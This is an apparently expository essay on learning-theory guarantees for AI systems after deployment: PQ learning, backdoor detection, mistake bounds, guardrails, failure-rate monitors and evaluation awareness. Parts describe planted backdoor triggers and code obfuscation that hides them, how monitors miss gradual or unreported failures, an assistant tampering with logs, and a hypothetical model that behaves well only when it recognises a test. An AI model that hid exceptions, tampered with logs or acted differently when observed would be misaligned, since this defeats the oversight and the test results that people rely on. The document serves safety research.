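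A stronger version of the theorem covers attackers who know h and the algorithm and can replace any number of inputs in a batch. It limits both the errors on the batch and the share of the batch made up of genuine inputs that the system rejects, so attackers can't make the assistant turn away most legitimate requests by flooding it with strange ones. However, the system must see the whole batch before it answers. This might work for invoices processed overnight, but not for a user waiting for a reply. Before release the lab has no deployment inputs, so it would first have to collect tasks without acting on them.

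Other researchers have studied learners that receive inputs one at a time, some from a fixed distribution and some from an attacker, and see the right answer after each. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) bounds errors and needless abstentions over T inputs by about d² × T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the attacker chooses the inputs in advance. For a million inputs, this bound is about 32,000 when d is 1 and more than a million when d is 6 or more. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) mentions a lower bound of order √T for classes of VC dimension 1, which is about 1,000 for a million inputs.

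### How often the system abstains after release

PQ learning limits abstentions on P because no limit on Q is possible in general. If every deployment input is of a new kind, the system may have to abstain on all of them. But the total variation bound applies to the inputs outside the accepted set just as it does to the failure region:

abstentions under Q ≤ abstentions under P + TV(P, Q).

If the assistant abstains on 1% of the tests and the distance is 0.05, it abstains on at most 6% of its deployment tasks, or 60,000 of the million. If the lab has underestimated the distance, the assistant abstains more often than expected, but the error guarantee still holds.

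Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version based on density ratios. Among inputs that are at most w times as likely in deployment as under P, the system's abstention rate is at most w times its rate under P. The system therefore still accepts most familiar tasks even when many others are new.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

A lab might prefer a single verdict on the deployment to a separate decision about every task. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives the same two kinds of data and either rejects the entire deployment sample or accepts it and returns a hypothesis. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

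- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its hypothesis has a deployment risk of at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Soundness has to hold for every deployment distribution, but the learner only needs to rule out differences between the two distributions that matter for the hypothesis class. Showing that the discrepancy is small would be enough, but computing it is impractical even for *halfspaces*, which are rules that output "yes" when a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold.

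Klivans and colleagues instead compare *moments*, which are averages of products of features. For the assistant, these might include the share of tasks with a payment and the share with both a payment and an outside recipient. Twenty yes-or-no features give 210 averages for single features and pairs, but about a million possible inputs. The learner rejects if any moment differs noticeably between the two samples. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer.

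If authorisation and the tag are each recorded as +1 or −1, their product averages exactly 1 in the tests. If 1% of deployment requests carry a copied tag, the average falls to 0.98. A sample of 300 logged requests would then have a 95% chance of containing at least one such request.

The proof requires every rule in the class to lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small under the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the training and deployment moments match, the gap is about as small in deployment as in training, and the fitted polynomial stays about as close to the two that enclose the right rule, so it is also close to the rule itself.

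Very different distributions can pass this test, including the earlier example, a deployment that uses only a random millionth of the possible inputs. The guarantee still holds because a rule with this sandwiching property can't have many undetected errors in such a patternless set.

A second test measures disagreement between hypotheses. The learner fits a hypothesis, finds the inputs on which hypotheses close to it disagree, and checks that few deployment inputs are among them. This works well for halfspaces with a threshold of zero. When the threshold is very high, almost every training input has the label "no", so the data contain little information about the weights, and the method can need exponentially many examples. Klivans and colleagues combine the disagreement test with a moment test to cover all halfspaces.

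Since then, researchers have extended the efficient algorithms to more classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) covers small networks that predict a number instead of "yes" or "no". It assumes a limit on the size of the correct answers in deployment and proves that some such limit is necessary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) returns to PQ learning. Its method repeatedly removes groups of inputs that are much more common in deployment than in training, which it finds using polynomials weighted by the classifier's answers. The method handles *DNF formulas*, which output "yes" if at least one of several conjunctions holds.

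The table gives some running times, where k is the number of features and O(·) hides a constant factor:

| Class | Distribution of training inputs | What the system can reject | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold zero | Log-concave, such as a Gaussian | Whole sample | Polynomial in k/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Whole sample | k^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform | Whole sample | k^O(log(s/ε)) |
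| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, with a condition on the tails of polynomials | Whole sample | Polynomial in k and 1/ε |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform | Single inputs | k^O(log² s) for a constant ε |

These classes are far simpler than language models, and even some of the algorithms classed as efficient are impractical. If the hidden constant were 1, the decision-tree algorithm would take about 10^18 steps for a tree with 100 leaves over 100 features at ε = 1%. For a general network with two hidden layers and four neurons in the first layer, the 2025 bound at ε = 0.1 includes a factor of roughly 2^320, ignoring constants.

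The restrictions on training inputs are hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that if the training distribution can be anything, rejecting whole samples is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. When a learner rejects a sample, it has detected some difference between the sample and the training data. Their method uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, until the learner accepts a region or almost all of the region's inputs come from either training or deployment. It then abstains on the regions that are almost all deployment. The equivalence implies that an efficient learner for halfspaces under every training distribution would solve a decades-old open problem about DNF formulas. Letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice avoids this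 difficulty for halfspaces, which is an argument for labs to design test inputs instead of sampling them.

Completeness is also a weak guarantee because it applies only when the two distributions are identical, which never happens in a real release. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies learners that must also accept small shifts. A PQ learner can provide this tolerance if it rejects the whole sample only when it would abstain on too much of it, because the total variation bound keeps abstentions low under a small shift.

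### When the class almost contains the right rule

An employer's policy probably doesn't exactly match any rule in a simple class. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs both before and after release, a learner can't in general guarantee that its errors and abstentions will total less than the order of √η. If η is one in 10,000, they could therefore total about 1%.

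The 2026 work on Chow filtering has the best known guarantee for this case. Suppose one rule is wrong on 0.1% of inputs under each distribution, no rule does better on the training inputs, and the system may abstain on 5% of those. The ceiling on errors among accepted deployment inputs is then

0.1% + (0.1% + 0.1%) / 0.05 = 4.1%,

plus ε. Allowing fewer abstentions raises the ceiling, because a system that abstains less has less room to reject a small group of training errors that has become common in deployment.

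### Detecting a planted exception

Someone with access to the assistant might alter it to misbehave on one particular input, the *trigger*. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a monitor could recognise the trigger as it arrives. The paper defines a game in which an attacker first chooses an input distribution and a function from a known class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces the function with another from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

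If the defender has unlimited computing time, the lowest achievable chance of a wrong verdict is on the order of d × ε, where d is the VC dimension, so detection is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender uses the function it received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, then predicts the answer on the suspicious input from these labeled examples. A sample this small will probably miss the altered region. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions contradict the function's answer.

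For a VC dimension of d = 20 and an exception covering one input in a million, the proof gives an error rate of about 0.03%. For a VC dimension of a billion, the same calculation gives an error rate better than guessing only if the exception covers less than about one input in 30 billion.

Detection depends on the attacker choosing the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could see the trigger first, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which one had been altered. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a class of functions that each answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, but no defender could do better than guess if the attacker saw the trigger first.

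They study planted exceptions as an analogy for a deceptive model, but acknowledge that the analogy breaks down here. A deceptive model's exceptions arise from its architecture and training data, not from a trigger drawn at random. Relearning may also reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process created it. If the assistant has learned "act if tagged", models trained on its answers to test tasks would probably learn that rule too, and they would then vote to approve a request with a copied tag.

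Limited computing time makes detection harder. Detection remains feasible for any class that can be learned efficiently, but under standard cryptographic assumptions it is infeasible for general programs, because an attacker can scramble the code to hide the exception. For decision trees with uniformly distributed yes-or-no inputs, there is a defence that takes very little computation. An exception that covers few inputs requires a leaf far from the root in either the original or the altered tree, so the defender only checks how deep the input goes. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a depth of 20 or more with a probability of at most 0.1%. This check is more promising against a deceptive model because it examines how the tree computes its answer without relearning anything, but nobody has a comparable method for large networks.

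### Stopping in the middle of a task

An assistant may take dozens of steps before it reaches an unfamiliar situation. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert and may stop partway. The learner receives full records of the expert's work on training tasks. For deployment tasks, it receives only the expert's observations, without the actions. For an assistant, these observations could be screen recordings from a new customer's staff.

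The algorithm chooses one policy that fits the training records and compares it with a few *validators*, other policies that also fit. The system continues while all of them agree and stops at the first disagreement. About 1/ρ validators are enough to catch all but a share ρ of the cases in which the expert would have acted differently. Among K + 1 policies drawn from the same source, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so any particular one is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Goel and colleagues extend this to the unknown expert with a game-theoretic argument.

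For policies that don't act at random, the number of records needed is about the logarithm of the number of policies, divided by ε², if the total loss on a task is bounded. Treating each step as a separate PQ problem would multiply that number by the square of the number of steps, or 2,500 for tasks with 50 steps. If policies can act at random, as language models do, the number of records needed grows to at least the order of 1/ε³.

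The guarantee covers only harm that occurs before the system stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, which is safe if there is somewhere to pull over. An assistant that cancels a flight and stops before booking the replacement leaves its user without a flight, even if it took no unauthorised action. Handing the rest of the task to a person helps only if someone is available in time. Requiring the validators to agree before any irreversible step wouldn't always prevent this, because they may first disagree about a page the assistant sees after cancelling.

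## Guarantees that rely on feedback after release

An assistant that hands a task back learns nothing from it unless somebody tells it the right answer. If people supply right answers after release, the assistant can keep correcting itself, which learning theorists call *online learning*. Some guarantees for online learning hold for any inputs in any order, so they still hold when the inputs shift. But they only limit the number of mistakes, which may not be enough when even one mistake is unacceptable.

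### The halving bound

Suppose the right rule belongs to a finite class H (the realisable case), and the learner answers each input by a majority vote of the version space. It then hears the right answer and discards every hypothesis that got it wrong. If the vote was wrong, at least half of the hypotheses were wrong, so each mistake at least halves the version space. After k mistakes, at most |H|/2^k hypotheses remain. The right rule is always among them, so this number is at least 1, and therefore

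k ≤ log₂|H|.

The file filter, with its 3.5 billion conjunctions, makes at most 31 mistakes whether it handles a million files or a billion, even if an attacker studies the filter before choosing each file. The proof doesn't assume that the files are drawn independently, and the limit has no failure probability δ.

The simple filter that starts by approving nothing does even better. Its first correction leaves at most 20 of its 40 requirements, and each later correction removes at least one more. So it holds back at most 21 safe files, and it never sends a file it should have held back.

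Larger classes make the bound useless, as they did for random samples. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, the bound is 112 billion mistakes, far more than could occur in a million tasks. The bound also depends heavily on the class containing a perfect rule. Without one, according to *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018), no algorithm can guarantee an expected excess over the best rule's mistakes below √(dT/8), where T is the number of inputs and d is the dimension defined next. For the file filter, d is at least 20, so the excess over a million tasks could be about 1,600.

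### Littlestone dimension

Counting hypotheses can overstate how many mistakes an adversary can force. A *mistake tree* is a plan for the adversary, with the first input at the top. Whatever the learner answers, the adversary declares it wrong and takes the other answer's branch to the next input. The plan works only if every path through the tree agrees with some hypothesis in the class. The exact number of mistakes the adversary can force is the *Littlestone dimension*, which is the depth of the deepest complete tree that meets this condition.

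An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes. Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s that a learner can always avoid making more, a result that *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) restates. For each possible answer, the learner computes the dimension of the set of hypotheses that would remain if that answer were correct, then gives the answer with the larger dimension. The two sets cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current input would produce a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible in a class of dimension d. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension, which can happen at most d times.

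Suppose a policy approves payments up to some limit, which is one of 100,000 possible amounts. The Littlestone dimension of the set of such policies is 16, and binary search finds the limit with at most 16 mistakes. Daga and Ramu (2026) extend this result to more complicated rules in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*. For policies that approve a band of amounts, with a lower and an upper limit, their formula gives 31. Their optimal learner for such bands makes more mistakes on random inputs than a more natural method does, so protecting against the worst case means more mistakes in ordinary use.

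If the limit can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary can ask about the midpoint of the possible range, declare the answer wrong, and repeat this forever with the half that remains, as *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) describes. But the class has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn from random payments. A filter that refuses anything above the largest payment it knows to be authorised errs only when a new payment is the largest authorised one so far. The probability of this is at most 1/t for the t-th random payment, so the expected number of mistakes in a million payments is at most about 14. Some classes are therefore learnable from random samples but not online, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out.

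The infinite dimension matters less in practice, because each further mistake requires an amount with one more binary digit. An adversary limited to 64-bit numbers can therefore force at most 64 mistakes. But thresholds matter beyond this example, since every class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long chains of them. This follows from a theorem cited in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018).

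### An argument from computational hardness

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that a lab cannot calculate the mistake bound of its own system. They treat a language model as an online learner that composes a response token by token, with the safe responses as its hypothesis class. The number of mistakes the model can make is then at least the Littlestone dimension of that class. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that even approximating this dimension closely takes more than polynomial time, under a widely believed assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict how many mistakes the model will make on a restricted request. They consider it good for safety that attackers have the same difficulty.

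The hardness result is sound, but it rules out only a fast method that works for every class. The dimension of particular classes, such as payment limits, is easy to calculate. The dimension is also never more than log₂|H|, which gives an easy upper bound of 19 for a class of a million hypotheses. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, strengthens the hardness result but also notes that a straightforward exact algorithm takes only moderately longer than polynomial time.

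The claim about attackers seems even weaker, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and does not need to know the dimension. Spelda and Stritecky report that a false hint in a prompt was enough to make a model answer incorrectly. Their experiments used only a few prompts about a single question, which is far too little to test a claim about computational complexity.

### When one mistake is too many

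If each of the filter's 31 possible mistakes costs $100, the total is at most $3,100, which a company might accept while the filter learns. At $10 million per mistake, the total could reach $310 million. Mistake bounds are useful when the company can afford the largest possible loss from one error multiplied by the number of errors before the system has learned.

Ruling out mistakes can require a very large number of abstentions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives a formula for the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions when learning thresholds. With 100,000 possible payment limits, a learner that is allowed no mistakes can have to abstain 99,999 times. If it is allowed one mistake, about 450 abstentions are enough. A learner that never abstains makes at most 16 mistakes.

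Researchers have therefore looked for extra assumptions under which a system can ask for help before it acts and still need less help over time.

### Imitating a demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a system that imitates a human demonstrator in a world that never resets. The system starts with a countable set of models of the demonstrator, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, a model counts as a top model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If the only actions are "approve" and "refuse", and two top models give "approve" a 90% and a 60% chance, the system approves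 with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

The main assumption is that the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, with some prior weight w. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model then stays among the top models forever. As long as it does, the system never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. So if the demonstrator would never take a certain unauthorised action, the system never takes it either, whatever the inputs.

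A similar guarantee holds for a demonstrator who is very reliable but not perfect. The probability of any action in a given situation, including the times the demonstrator acts on request, is at most twice what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. If the demonstrator's chance of an unauthorised action is at most one in a billion in every situation, the chance of at least one unauthorised action across a million single-action tasks is at most 0.2% plus α/w.

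The guarantee on the number of questions is much weaker. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so questions must become rare eventually. But with two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.05%, which makes α/w 5%, the limit is about 39 trillion. The theorem would allow the assistant to ask about every one of its million tasks.

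The results of a toy experiment were more encouraging. The system learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three in eight steps involved a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps. However, the starting set included the true model, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic.

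### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between inputs rather than a prior over models. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees them and can only ask a mentor what to do. The key assumption, *local generalisation*, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar input increases the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

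This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose inputs lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own right action, and knowing the mentor's action in one section doesn't help predict it in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds only about 1 in 40,000 to the chance of catastrophe. But over a million tasks the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will, in some environments, almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the long run.

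Their positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if inputs cannot concentrate too heavily in any small region. The agent predicts the mentor's action with a standard online learning method, which limits the number of mistakes, and asks the mentor at random times to keep learning. It also asks whenever it has no record of the mentor taking the predicted action on a nearby input, which limits the harm from each mistake.

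Over a million tasks, with each input described by a single number, the leading terms of the bounds give about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 × L to the chance of catastrophe, or about 1% in total when L is 1. The agent would ask about 100,000 questions. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which could easily increase them tenfold. With ten numbers per input, the same terms give an added risk of about 50%, and the agent would ask about 720,000 questions. The theorem shows that learning without catastrophe is possible in principle, but an assistant's inputs take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a deployment of this size.

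Local generalisation is doubtful for permissions, as is the earlier assumption that nearby inputs have the same right answer. Without some such assumption, any departure from the mentor's choice could be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent then can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be careless too.

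### A bound on harm for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the danger of each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail starts with a countable set of theories about the world, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights using everything it observes. Each theory gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm in the current context. The guardrail combines these probabilities into an upper bound on the true probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

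For independent observations from a fixed distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory converges to 1, provided its prior weight is not zero and no two theories make identical predictions. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the largest weight, the cautious theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because otherwise its product would be smaller. Its prediction is therefore a valid upper bound from some point on, but the proposition does not specify when that point comes, so a lab could not know whether it had passed it.

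The result for dependent data is more relevant to deployment because it allows observations to depend on each other and on the agent's actions. It relies on the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight never rises in expectation. By *Ville's inequality*, a non-negative quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

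If α is smaller than δ times that prior weight, the true theory always stays in the set of top theories, which the guardrail selects by the same rule as the imitator. The highest harm probability that any theory in this set assigns is then an upper bound on the true harm probability, for all actions and all times at once.

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, so α must be below 0.05%. The assistant is about to send a file. The probability of harm is 0.01% under a theory with 99.9% of the posterior weight, and 90% under a theory with the remaining 0.1%. The weighted average is 0.1%, but the guardrail's bound is 90%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

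Keeping the guarantee requires blocking more actions as the true theory's prior weight falls. If the prior follows description length, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior weight of about 10^(−301). Almost any theory that predicts harm could then block an action. Nobody knows the true theory's weight in advance, and a lab that overestimates it loses the guarantee without warning.

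Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too high. The agent had to work out from experience which of 1,024 possible reward vectors was correct. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, small values of α made the guardrail reject almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories' harm predictions, and sometimes led to more explosions and less reward.

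With equal prior weights, a 95% guarantee in this experiment would require α below about 0.00005. The theorem therefore seems to apply mainly where the guardrail is too cautious to be useful. If the agent will take a million actions, the bound on each one also has to be very low.

### How quickly a monitor notices a higher failure rate

A lab could also deploy the assistant and stop it if it fails too often. Repeatedly testing the failure rate raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing twenty versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. A test based on Ville's inequality stays valid however often the lab checks the failure rate.

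Suppose the lab expects a failure rate of at most 0.1% and wants to notice a rate of 1%. The monitor starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10 after each failure and by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, after each success. If the chance of failure on each task, given everything before it, is at most 0.1%, the score's expected value never rises, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds even if the deployment never ends and the inputs keep changing.

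If the rate is 1% from the start, the score grows by a geometric average of about 1.014 times per task. At that pace it would reach 20 after 213 tasks, but because it jumps past 20 at a failure, the average is closer to 275 tasks. By then the assistant has taken about three unauthorised actions, instead of the 10,000 it would take over all 1,000,000 tasks. An alarm level of 1,000, which limits false alarms to 0.1%, raises the average to about 550 tasks.

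An increase in the failure rate is harder to detect when it comes later, because a long period with few failures lowers the score. If the assistant fails at 0.1% for 500,000 tasks and then at 1%, the score needs about 240,000 more tasks, with about 2,400 failures, to recover. To fix this, the lab can start a new score at every task, give each a millionth of the initial value, and add the scores up. Ville's inequality still applies to the sum, and the monitor detects the change within 1,400 tasks on average.

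The monitor can also miss smaller increases. At failure rates below about 0.39%, its score tends to fall, so it may never raise an alarm even if the rate is almost four times what the lab expected. Adding scores designed for 0.2% or 0.5% would help, but the monitor would then respond slightly more slowly to a 1% failure rate.

### Conformal methods under drift

*Conformal prediction* uses a system's own scores to limit how often it excludes the right answer. Suppose the lab has 999 labelled tasks and records how unlikely the system rated the right answer to each. If the next task comes from the same distribution, its right answer's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is the highest with probability 0.1%. A system that excludes every answer scoring above the previous maximum therefore excludes the right answer only 0.1% of the time. It can ask for help if more than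 one answer remains. A shift with a total variation distance of 0.05 could raise the exclusion rate for right answers to 5.1%, the same additive loss as for a fixed test result.

An assistant that gets feedback after each task can adjust how much risk it accepts. Suppose it gives each task a risk score between 0 and 1, and acts only if the score is below a cutoff that starts at 1. The cutoff falls by 0.00999 after each failure and rises by 0.00001 after any other task, but never above 1. Once the cutoff reaches zero, the assistant hands over every task until the cutoff rises above zero again.

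The cutoff's total decrease can exceed its starting value plus its total increase by at most one step. Over a million tasks, this allows at most 1,100 failures, or 0.11%, whatever the inputs and however poor the risk scores. Poor scores only make the assistant hand over more work. But the guarantee covers the average failure rate, so an attacker could still cause about 100 failures in a row before the assistant stopped acting.

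### Late and missing labels

All of these methods weaken when feedback arrives late. If a report reaches the file filter 1,000 tasks after the mistake, the filter may repeat the mistake on every task in between, and the limit on its mistakes rises from 31 to about 31,000. With a delay of 10,000 tasks, an assistant with a failure rate of 1% can take about 100 more unauthorised actions before the monitor can react. Asking a mentor is even more sensitive to delay, because an answer that arrives after the action is useless.

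The company can sometimes postpone the action instead. A mistaken payment does little harm if it is held for a day and reviewers catch it in that time. Deleting an archive is much less serious if the company keeps a copy for a month. Such delays let the company use methods that tolerate mistakes for more of the assistant's work.

Missing reports weaken these guarantees less if they are missing at random. The halving learner needs reports only of its mistakes, so if people report a random 10% of them, the expected number of mistakes rises from at most 31 to at most 310. The monitor is more sensitive to missing reports. At a true failure rate of 1%, it takes about 1,500 tasks instead of 275 to detect the problem if only half of the failures are reported, and it may never detect it if less than about 39% are. None of these methods limits how often a certain kind of failure happens if nobody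 ever reports it.

The assistant might interfere with the reports, for example by deleting a log. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the log records harm. The two make the same predictions until the log first contains an error, so observations up to that point cannot distinguish them, and both stay in the top set if α is small enough. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

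## How far tests and deployment differ for current AI systems

A classifier that can separate test tasks from deployment tasks gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between them. Language models can act as that classifier, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Researchers have measured it mainly because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use.

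### How well models recognise tests

The usual measure of how well a detector tells tests from real use is the *area under the curve* (AUC). It is the probability that the detector gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark dedicated to models' ability to make this distinction, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), AUCs across nine frontier models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

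Li and colleagues built a successor with 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five either-or questions, such as whether the output will go to a user or to a grader. Its score is the share of answers that point to a test. Questions that work well for one model can leave another near chance, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the data to choose the best set for each model. Twelve models then scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their predecessors.

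In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activations of six open models, rather than asking the models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, the model reads in one prompt that it is talking to a real user and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the average difference in activations between the two as a detector. In every model, at the best layer, it separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses made no mention of being tested, and the detector predicted which responses did mention it barely better than a random direction in activation space. A lab that only counts such remarks will probably miss most cases in which a model recognizes a test.

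### From a detection score to a distance

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share x of real transcripts as tests. If the total variation distance is t, it can flag at most a share x + t of the tests, and never more than all of them. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both shares, and the AUC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. That area is therefore at most

∫₀^(1−t) (x + t) dx + t = 1/2 + t − t²/2.

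Solving for t gives

t ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.83 thus implies a distance of at least 0.42. The distance is this small only if 42% of the tests can be identified with certainty, 42% of the real transcripts can too, and the remaining tests and transcripts cannot be told apart. If the assistant's tests were as recognisable as these, the additive bound on its deployment risk would be at least 41.8%, even after 3,000 clean tests.

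| Detector | AUC | Distance at least | Additive ceiling at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal signal, Heidari and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.23 | 22.6% |
| Weakest of 12 models, Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.31 | 30.8% |
| Best model on the 2025 benchmark | 0.83 | 0.42 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.53 | 53.2% |
| Best result on agentic transcripts, 2025 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 68.5% |

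Sampling error has little effect. With 746 transcripts, the true value could be about 0.87 rather than 0.89, which would reduce the lower limit on the distance from 0.53 to 0.49. The models also need not have answered honestly, because any detector, however bad, gives a valid lower limit.

Williams and colleagues obtained a much larger distance at OpenAI. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT use. It labelled 99.5% of those from MonorepoBench, a private coding benchmark, as tests. Subtracting the 5.38% shows that MonorepoBench's distance from real use is at least 0.94.

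The density ratio also gives a weak bound. GPT-5.2 judged 0.5% of MonorepoBench transcripts and 94.6% of production transcripts to be real use, so, apart from sampling error, some inputs must be at least about 190 times as common in production. A ceiling of 0.1% on test risk therefore becomes a ceiling of at least about 19% in deployment.

### What a large distance leaves open

With these numbers, neither bound can put a low ceiling on deployment risk based on the tests, but the risk itself may still be low. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it told tests from deployment mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A system whose actions don't depend on format could fail equally often in tests and in deployment.

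The two-system argument applies here with realistic numbers. Suppose one assistant never takes an unauthorised action. Another takes none on tasks it classifies as tests, but takes one on 1% of the tasks it classifies as real. If the second assistant recognises tests as reliably as GPT-5.2 recognised MonorepoBench, it has an 86% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. It then takes about 9,500 unauthorised actions in the million deployment tasks.

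The distances also depend on which transcripts represent real use. In the collection by Li and colleagues, 44% of the real transcripts were agentic, compared with 24% of the tests, so a detector that only checked for tool use would score 0.60. The real transcripts also came from several models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. This variation reflects differences in the models' replies rather than in the inputs the system will receive after release.

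Li and colleagues acknowledge that their public data are unlikely to match any company's real traffic. The comparison at OpenAI used real traffic and one model throughout, so it avoids both problems. But it compared a coding benchmark with ChatGPT conversations, so some of the 0.94 must reflect the difference in subject. The distance between the benchmark and a coding assistant's traffic could well be smaller.

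### Changing the signs of a test

Researchers can test more directly whether recognition affects behaviour by changing recognition while keeping the tasks the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere.

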